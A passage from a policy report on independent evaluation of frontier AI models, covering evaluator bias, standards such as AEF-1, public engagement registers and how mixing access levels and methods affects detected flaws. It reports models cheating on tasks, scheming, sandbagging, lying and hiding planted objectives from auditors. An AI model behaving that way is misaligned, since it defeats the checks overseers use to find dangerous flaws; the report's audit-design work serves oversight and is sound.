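- **OpenAI's o3:** in April 2025 METR reported that the model had tried to cheat in roughly 1% to 2% of its attempts at METR's tasks.
- **Claude Opus 4:** in May 2025 Anthropic's system card disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early version, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often.
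- **Anthropic's risk report:** METR's 2026 review found the company's case on automated research inadequate.

These cases show that evaluators invited by a developer don't always keep quiet about problems they find. Harsh findings don't always end the relationship, either. Anthropic named METR as one of its evaluators after METR had found the serious flaw in Anthropic's monitoring system.

But published criticism cannot show how often evaluators soften their conclusions. If evaluators toned down half of their harsh findings, the public would still see the other half and might think the evaluators candid. Some bad news is also less damaging to publish. Apollo's warning concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic could still change, so disclosing it did the company less harm than a warning about the finished model would have. Better evidence would come from an evaluator that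 publicly advised against a valuable launch just before it was due.

### Matching safeguards to biases

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independent testing. Evaluation groups founded the forum in December 2025, and members of METR, SecureBio and other groups drafted the standard. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which has co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, proposes stricter and more detailed safeguards. Evaluators benefit from rules they can already meet, but some of these rules would be uncomfortable for them.

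| Kind of bias | Main safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | No payment that depends on the result; less reliance on one client | Harsh reports may still cost future work |
| Fear of losing access | Evaluators disclose when access was inadequate | The developer can still stop inviting them |
| Equity and personal ties | No direct equity for lead auditors; disclosure; waiting periods between jobs | Friendships and shared assumptions |
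| Control over publication | Developers cannot delete unfavourable findings | Developers can hire evaluators that accept worse terms |
| Choosing a lenient evaluator | An oversight body inspects evaluators' work | No such body exists for frontier AI |
| Choosing a narrow scope | Evaluators may widen the scope and must state what they left out | The developer may refuse the extra access |
| Publishing the best result | Evaluators register their plans before testing | Unregistered tests stay hidden |

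AEF-1 guards against bias from fees mainly by banning payment that depends on the result. SecureBio, which has adopted the standard, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, and it states in every public report whether it received funding. These rules are sensible, but *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that banning payment by result isn't enough, because an evaluator may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. It prefers that someone other than the audited company pay, and calls for progress on this by the end of 2026.

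Few arrangements so far require someone other than the developer to pay the evaluator. Under the White House accord, companies will hire their own auditors, and the EU Code also allows the developer to pay. *Frontier AI Auditing* requires outside payment only from the third of its four levels of assurance, and says that audits at that level are not yet feasible. For audits that are feasible today, it would accept lesser safeguards, such as having several clients, publishing the terms and making people wait before moving between an evaluator and a company it audits.

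These rules do least to prevent bias from fear of losing access. SecureBio says in its public reports when it had too little access to assess something properly. This helps readers but doesn't protect SecureBio if the developer takes offence. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

Giving developers lower ratings for disclosing little would discourage secrecy, but it would also make the ratings somewhat less accurate. Shlegeris recalls that AI Lab Watch, a website that rated developers, gave Google a low score for security because the company had disclosed little about it. Some Google DeepMind employees then found the ratings less credible. An auditor can avoid this by reporting its best estimate of the risk separately from how much information the company withheld.

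The rules on personal ties in *Frontier AI Auditing* take account of the shortage of experts. Someone who had recently left Anthropic, for example, could do a narrow technical job in an audit of the company but could not lead it. This seems a reasonable compromise, provided the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge it. The paper also suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a practice that a study of British financial audits linked to better work.

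AEF-1 is more useful against developers' control over publication. A developer can read SecureBio's draft and point out confidential business information, but cannot remove a result for being embarrassing. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. SecureBio also goes beyond the standard by publishing its own report or statement alongside the developer's, where disclosure is safe, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

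However, an evaluator's principles bind only that evaluator. A developer that dislikes SecureBio's terms can look for a group that will sign away its right to publish, so voluntary standards may push some developers towards evaluators that haven't adopted them. Legislation could close this gap, and the FRONTIER Act's rule on simultaneous reporting would partly do so.

Shopping for a lenient evaluator is harder to regulate because leniency can look like an honest choice of method. Two groups might both meet AEF-1, disclose their income and publish in full, but one might spend two days trying to overcome a model's refusals while the other spends two weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an independent body to inspect auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Inspectors could repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

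### Data that would settle the question

A public register of all engagements would be the most useful first step. Before testing began, the developer and evaluator would record the model (or a codename), who chose the evaluator, the fee, the scope and the access. Later they would add the report, or a note that the work had ended without one. Registration matters more than publication alone because it would reveal tests that never led to a report. Leading medical journals took the same approach in 2004, when they announced they would require researchers to register clinical trials in advance.

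After a few years, the register would show whether developers dropped evaluators that had criticised them and how many engagements ended with no published findings. It would also make it risky for developers to commission three tests and publish only one. But it could not prove that letting developers choose their evaluators biases the findings. If evaluators chosen by developers wrote fewer harsh reports than government testers, that might be because careful companies invite more outsiders and also build safer models.

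Answering that question requires assigning some evaluators at random. A regulator or clearinghouse could take a sample of models that developers had already sent to evaluators they chose, then pick a second evaluator at random for each model and give it the same version, scope and access. If the randomly chosen evaluators consistently found more problems, developer choice would be the likely cause.

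Researchers could get an answer sooner by training models with known flaws and sending them to evaluators among their ordinary jobs. They would learn how often each evaluator caught the flaws, and the register would show whether developers favoured the evaluators that missed the most. Evaluators would have to agree to take part without knowing which models had the known flaws, since they might otherwise try harder on those.

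If the true detection rates were 67% for randomly drawn evaluators and 40% for those picked by developers, a study would need about 50 tests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Few of the important models released each year are likely to have a flaw that someone can later confirm, so collecting enough tests from ordinary releases could take many years.

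The EU's AI Office could start part of the register now, because signatories already have to tell it which evaluators they chose and why. Publishing the names, dates and scope of those engagements would reveal few trade secrets. The office would still have to ask about evaluators whose work a company commissioned but left out of its report.

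## Should evaluators get different access and methods, and who can arrange it?

An honest evaluator can still miss a flaw that its access doesn't reveal. If all evaluators of a model have the same access, they share a limit on what they can find, called a common ceiling here. Adding evaluators of the same kind brings the combined result closer to that ceiling but never above it.

### How a common ceiling works

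Suppose that evaluators can detect 60% of the serious flaws a model might have with API access alone. Another 30% are detectable only with deeper access, such as activations or fine-tuning, and 10% are not detectable with either. An evaluator with enough access to detect a flaw catches it half the time, independently of other evaluators.

Three API-only evaluators will all miss a flaw of the first kind 12.5% of the time (0.5³). They have no chance of catching the others, so the share they miss is

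(0.6 × 0.5³) + 0.3 + 0.1 = 47.5%.

If one of the three has deep access, the group also catches half of the flaws that need it.

| Evaluators | Share of flaws they all miss |
|---|---|
| Three API-only | 47.5% |
| Two API-only, one deep | 32.5% |
| One API-only, two deep | 25% |
| Three deep | About 21% |
| Any number, all API-only | At least 40% |
| Any number, all deep | At least 10% |

Evaluators find the most flaws when they all have deep access, so there is no reason here to give one less access just to make it different from the others. Mixing access levels makes sense when a developer has to ration deep access. Giving one evaluator deep access cuts the share of flaws missed by 15 percentage points, giving it to a second cuts the share by another 7.5, and a third by less than 4. If three equally risky models each have three evaluators, and only three of the nine can have deep access,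 it is better to give each model one evaluator with deep access (32.5% of flaws missed) than to give one model all three (about 39% missed on average).

Using different methods would help even if evaluators got no extra access. The calculation assumes that evaluators make independent mistakes, but three API-only evaluators who all ran the same tests might miss the same flaws. In the worst case, together they would miss 70% of the flaws, as many as one of them would alone. If their methods differed enough to make their misses independent, they would miss 47.5%.

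### Experiments that varied access

The best-known experiment is an auditing game, in which researchers plant a problem in a model and other people try to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

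The result is consistent with a ceiling but is only weak evidence for one. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API-only team. The successful teams also received both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which mattered more.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes having AI agents replay the game, which they can do afresh as often as researchers like, whereas human auditors know the answer after their first attempt. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Tools for reading the model's internal states and tools for searching its training data were both key to winning, which suggests that deep access to a model does not replace access to records of how the developer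 made it.

Another game gave one team more access partway through. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to work out which of five models were sandbagging, or hiding their true abilities during tests. The team first used prompts, transcripts and the models' activations, and classified one model correctly. After it had spent more time with the models and the organisers had also let it train them, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

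Training access was more useful than that score implies. Training on a single correct example of how to answer a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. It also improved some honest models, so the team couldn't tell which models had been sandbagging. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is may not need to know whether it was sandbagging.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied access more systematically. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then changed how much of the audited model each could see, how many responses it could study and how large the auditor itself was. They tried this on three tasks:

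- **Unequal treatment:** the auditors estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups. Seeing inside the classifier barely helped, because the answer depends on its outputs. More queries and larger auditors helped more.
- **Faked answers:** the auditors tried to tell whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to a different one. Auditors that saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many they saw. Access to internal states was what helped most.
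- **Lies:** the auditors tried to spot lies by four open-weight language models. In the results below, the score is the chance that an auditor rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 50% is guesswork.

The lie detectors scored 90% with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal layers. They scored 92% with only 100 transcripts and activations from one layer, and 98% with those activations and 3,000 transcripts. Adding more layers improved scores very little on average, though one of the four models was an exception. But when the detectors with the most data and access were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, their average score fell from 99% to 67%. On one kind of lie, more access to the model's internals lowered their score slightly.

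The value of deep access therefore depends heavily on what the evaluator is trying to find out. A regulator worried about discrimination might do better to pay for more queries, while one worried about a developer faking its answers should insist on internal access. But two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, and all three used automated auditors, so the exact figures may not carry over to people testing a frontier model.

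### When different methods beat deeper access

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that tools for looking inside a model can be less useful than good ways of questioning it. They planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to disclose it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

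Using ordinary conversation, the agent found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, which gave the model many pieces of unfinished text to continue, raised this to 58% without access to the model's internal states. Tools that did use internal states raised the average success rate from about 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confessing.

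The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and an agent running on a stronger model might make better use of activations. The best tool also bypasses the model's usual conversation format, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. Developers don't always offer customers that option, so even a "black-box" evaluator may need special permission.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) helps explain when query access is enough. In that study, an auditing agent looked for biases planted in models that answered clinical questions. The more often a model mentioned the bias in its reasoning trace, the more successful the agent tended to be without internal access (a correlation of 0.79). When internal access is limited, whoever allocates it might therefore reserve it for testing models whose reasoning reveals little.

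AuditBench also provides some of the best evidence for mixing methods. Petri, an automated tool, holds many probing conversations with a model and summarises them. With these summaries the agent did slightly worse overall than with ordinary conversation alone, but it noticed different things:

| Hidden behaviour | Found through ordinary conversation | Found with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users' mistakes | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
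| Withholding help that might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

If runs are independent, two investigations by ordinary conversation would catch the first behaviour about 46% of the time. One investigation of each kind would catch it about 74% of the time and still catch the second behaviour about 97% of the time. An allocator that chose only the method with the highest overall score would lose this benefit.

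Extra tools can also be distracting. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as the others. This weakens the invented example's assumption that an evaluator with deep access is just as good at the ordinary work. If time spent on activations cut a deep evaluator's chance of catching an API-visible flaw from 50% to 30%, three deep evaluators would miss about 34% of all flaws, while two deep evaluators and one API-only evaluator would miss about 32%. A mixed group can therefore be slightly better even when deep access is plentiful.

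### What a spread costs

Each evaluator with deep access is another possible source of leaks. If each has a 1% chance of causing a serious leak, three together have about a 3% chance. Each new one adds almost the same amount of risk, but in the invented example it adds only half as much benefit as the one before, so at some point adding another isn't worth the risk.

Better security would make it safer to give evaluators deep access. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators analyse a model's internal states through an interface that doesn't expose its weights. They also suggest temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms for sensitive documents. Special hardware could protect both sides by hiding the model from the evaluator and the test questions from the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic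 and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If the technology works on frontier models, there will be less need to ration deep access, though the reasons for mixing methods would still apply.

Giving evaluators different access also takes more of the developer's staff time. Evaluators with identical access can share instructions and accounts, while those with different access need separate permissions and probably help from different engineers. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated liaison and standard protocols, which would reduce this work but not eliminate it.

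The third drawback is that results become hard to compare. Suppose an evaluator with access to activations finds that Google's model conceals its reasoning, and one with only API access finds no such problem in OpenAI's. A customer can't tell whether OpenAI's model is more honest or its evaluator couldn't detect the problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes little agreement on the protocols or scope of outside assessments, or on how to disclose the results. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany each evaluation, partly because the field lacks reporting standards.

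A summary can show readers that two tests differed, but it can't make the results comparable. To give customers one fair comparison, evaluators could all spend the first three of their 20 business days on the same test, with the same access and settings. They could use the other 17 days however they liked.

### Stating what an evaluation can support

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The AALs are broader than Charnock and colleagues' access levels because they also cover the company's records, staff and decisions.

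| Level | Typical access and length | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries, reasoning traces, logits and a few documents; weeks to a few months | Dangers that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals, safety records and staff interviews; months | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
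| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant decisions; several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of models, hardware and sites | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

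The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It said in January 2026 that AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

The levels would discourage readers from treating several shallow reports as equivalent to one deep one. If, in the invented example, one model in five has a serious flaw and evaluators never raise false alarms, three clean API-only reports would leave about an 11% chance that the model is flawed, while three from deep evaluators would leave about 5%. Without a label, a reader would see three clean reports in either case.

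But an AAL describes a single audit, so readers can't learn from it whether several auditors used the same methods. Only AAL-4 explicitly calls for independently selected teams with "no shared dependencies", and nobody can do an AAL-4 audit yet. Two AAL-1 audits with deliberately different methods would be possible today, and it would be easy to note the difference on a label.

### Matching the method to the evaluator

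Assigning methods to evaluators at random would waste scarce staff. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, offer criteria for deciding who should create a particular test. Their criteria are for designing tests, but they acknowledge that designing a test is sometimes hard to separate from running it.

An allocator would first work out which evaluators have the expertise in the danger and the method, the security clearance, the model access, and the money to do the job. It would then decide which of them is most suitable. Speed matters more if the danger is close, and independence matters more if an accident would mostly hurt people outside the company. A conflict of interest is easier to tolerate when a public body can check whether the test works.

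Thurnherr and colleagues apply the criteria to three examples. They assign government institutes the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, because it may need classified information and deep access to the model. A second test might compare people who have the model with people who don't, to measure how much it helps people use unclassified information to develop such a weapon. This requires biologists but not deep access, so Thurnherr and colleagues would have public bodies fund several outside groups and perhaps also require developers to produce tests. They recommend the same for cyberattack tests that use only queries.

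Since then, the UK institute has built its hardest cyber test with a private security company. This is closer to another of their options, joint development by a government and a contractor. Both choices seem defensible, because a government can afford one very elaborate test, while several independent groups are more likely to think of different attacks.

Some useful evaluators will have no special access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests. In the invented example, they might find some of the 10% of flaws that no evaluator could see before release.

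A sensible mix of evaluators for one frontier model might therefore include a government team testing a helpful-only version for weapons risks, a specialist group using the model's activations to look for deception, and biologists running a study with volunteers. After release, academics could study the public version. Each group would have a reason for its level of access, and none would need access to everything.

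### Who could arrange the spread

An allocator needs four things to arrange this. It must see every engagement, or it won't notice when five companies rely on the same evaluator and the same test. It must understand the model well enough to tell what access each method requires. It must be able to keep secrets, because a list of what each evaluator could not examine would also show which parts of the model are least tested. And it must have the power to compel access when a developer refuses.

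| Allocator | Sees every engagement | Understands the model | Holds secrets | Can compel access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Only its own | Yes | Yes | Yes, to its own models |
| Licensing regulator, under the July FRONTIER Act | Partly, through verifiers' reports | Partly | Probably | Yes, if Congress passes it |
| EU AI Office | Most, but often only at release | Partly | Yes | Yes, under Article 92 |
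| Assignment body with a compulsory fund | Those it pays for | Partly | Probably | Only with a law behind it |
| British and American institutes | Mainly their own | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Voluntary clearinghouse | Its members' | Partly | Partly | No |
| Insurer | Its clients' | Little | Partly | Only by refusing cover |

The developer scores best on the four requirements for any single model, because it could immediately give one evaluator activations and another its training records without asking anyone. But the requirements only measure whether it is able to vary access and methods, and a developer inclined towards evaluator shopping could arrange a wide variety of tests that all avoided the same weak point. The developer also can't see what its competitors' evaluators are doing, so it can't prevent evaluations across the industry from sharing the same limit.

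The British and American institutes have the opposite problem, because they are willing to examine models deeply but can't make companies submit them. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic supports compulsory testing in principle, so its refusal is good evidence that an institute can't count on goodwill. In the United States, the Trump administration told a handful of companies that it would not publish its framework for voluntary model reviews. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that people in the industry worried that companies outside that group might not take part in reviews they knew so little about.

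A clearinghouse with an excellent register could still fail for the same reason. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that a public body negotiate access on behalf of outside evaluators, which would combine a clearinghouse's strengths with a government's. The evaluators would bring different methods, and the public body would see the contracts and have more bargaining power than a small research group. The public body would still need a law to deal with a developer that refused.

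A licensing regulator could influence methods earlier. Under the July FRONTIER Act, every verifier would have to submit its methods for approval, so the Under Secretary would know if all the applicants relied on short, query-based tests. The bill doesn't require a variety of methods, but it would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment from a verifier with a different approach.

Among existing independent bodies, the EU's AI Office comes closest to meeting all four requirements, because it receives Signatories' reports and can draw on the Commission's powers under Article 92. Its main weaknesses are that it has a small staff and gets information late. The Office can learn from a Model Report that nobody looked at activations, but if the report arrives on release day, the easiest time to fix the problem has passed. Earlier notice of each planned engagement would help the Office more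 than further powers.

The EU Code of Practice describes in Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 what each evaluator should receive at a minimum, but it does not require two evaluators of the same model to differ. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code's definition of "appropriate" covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes, which they match to their three access levels. A company's practice might meet any of these standards, but nothing obliges the company to use all three at once. Halden, the imaginary Signatory, could therefore turn away the only cyberattack group that wanted activations and still comply.

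The AI Office could encourage variety without rewriting the Code. For example, it could ask each Signatory to name the main kinds of flaw that its evaluators' access and methods could not have revealed. The Signatory might still choose the first evaluator, but the AI Office or a clearinghouse could choose a second to test for those flaws.

### A trial of mixed teams

Researchers could directly test whether it is worth arranging for evaluators to have different access and methods. They could take 18 copies of an open-weight model, plant a different flaw in each of 12, and leave the other six unaltered. They would then recruit 12 teams, randomly give six API-only access and six deep access, and randomly assign each team one of several methods. All the teams would have the same budget, and each would examine all 18 copies without talking to the other teams.

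The researchers could group the teams after testing rather than in advance, by combining their results into all 220 possible sets of three: 20 with only API-only teams, 90 with two API-only teams and one deep team, 90 with one API-only team and two deep teams, and 20 with only deep teams. For each set, they would count the flaws that at least one team found and the clean models that at least one team wrongly flagged. They could also compare sets in which teams shared a method against sets in which they didn't.

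The first phase of the sandbagging game allowed 160 person-hours for five models. At that rate, the trial would take about 6,900 person-hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. An industry that plans to invest billions in evaluation could afford this, but 12 flaws are too few for a precise answer. AI agents could provide a larger sample, since Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 896 times for each set of tools. The human teams would then test whether the agents' results apply to people.

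Researchers have already tried parts of this design. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blinded test in which researchers added flaws inside the tool that the AI auditor used to query each model. Flawed and clean models answered in the same form, and the researchers recorded every call to check whether the auditor had tried to peek. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own auditing methods on five models. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not accuse the two harmless ones. The three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so the proposed trial would need harder cases.

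Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the trial would be better at comparing groups of evaluators than at predicting how much they would miss in a real model. An allocator needs that comparison to decide how to use deep access. If mixed groups found nearly as much as all-deep groups, the allocator should spread deep access thinly across many models. If they found much less, the money would be better spent on making deep access safe enough for everyone. If using different methods helped at every level of access, even an allocator with no legal power could help by tracking who uses which method.
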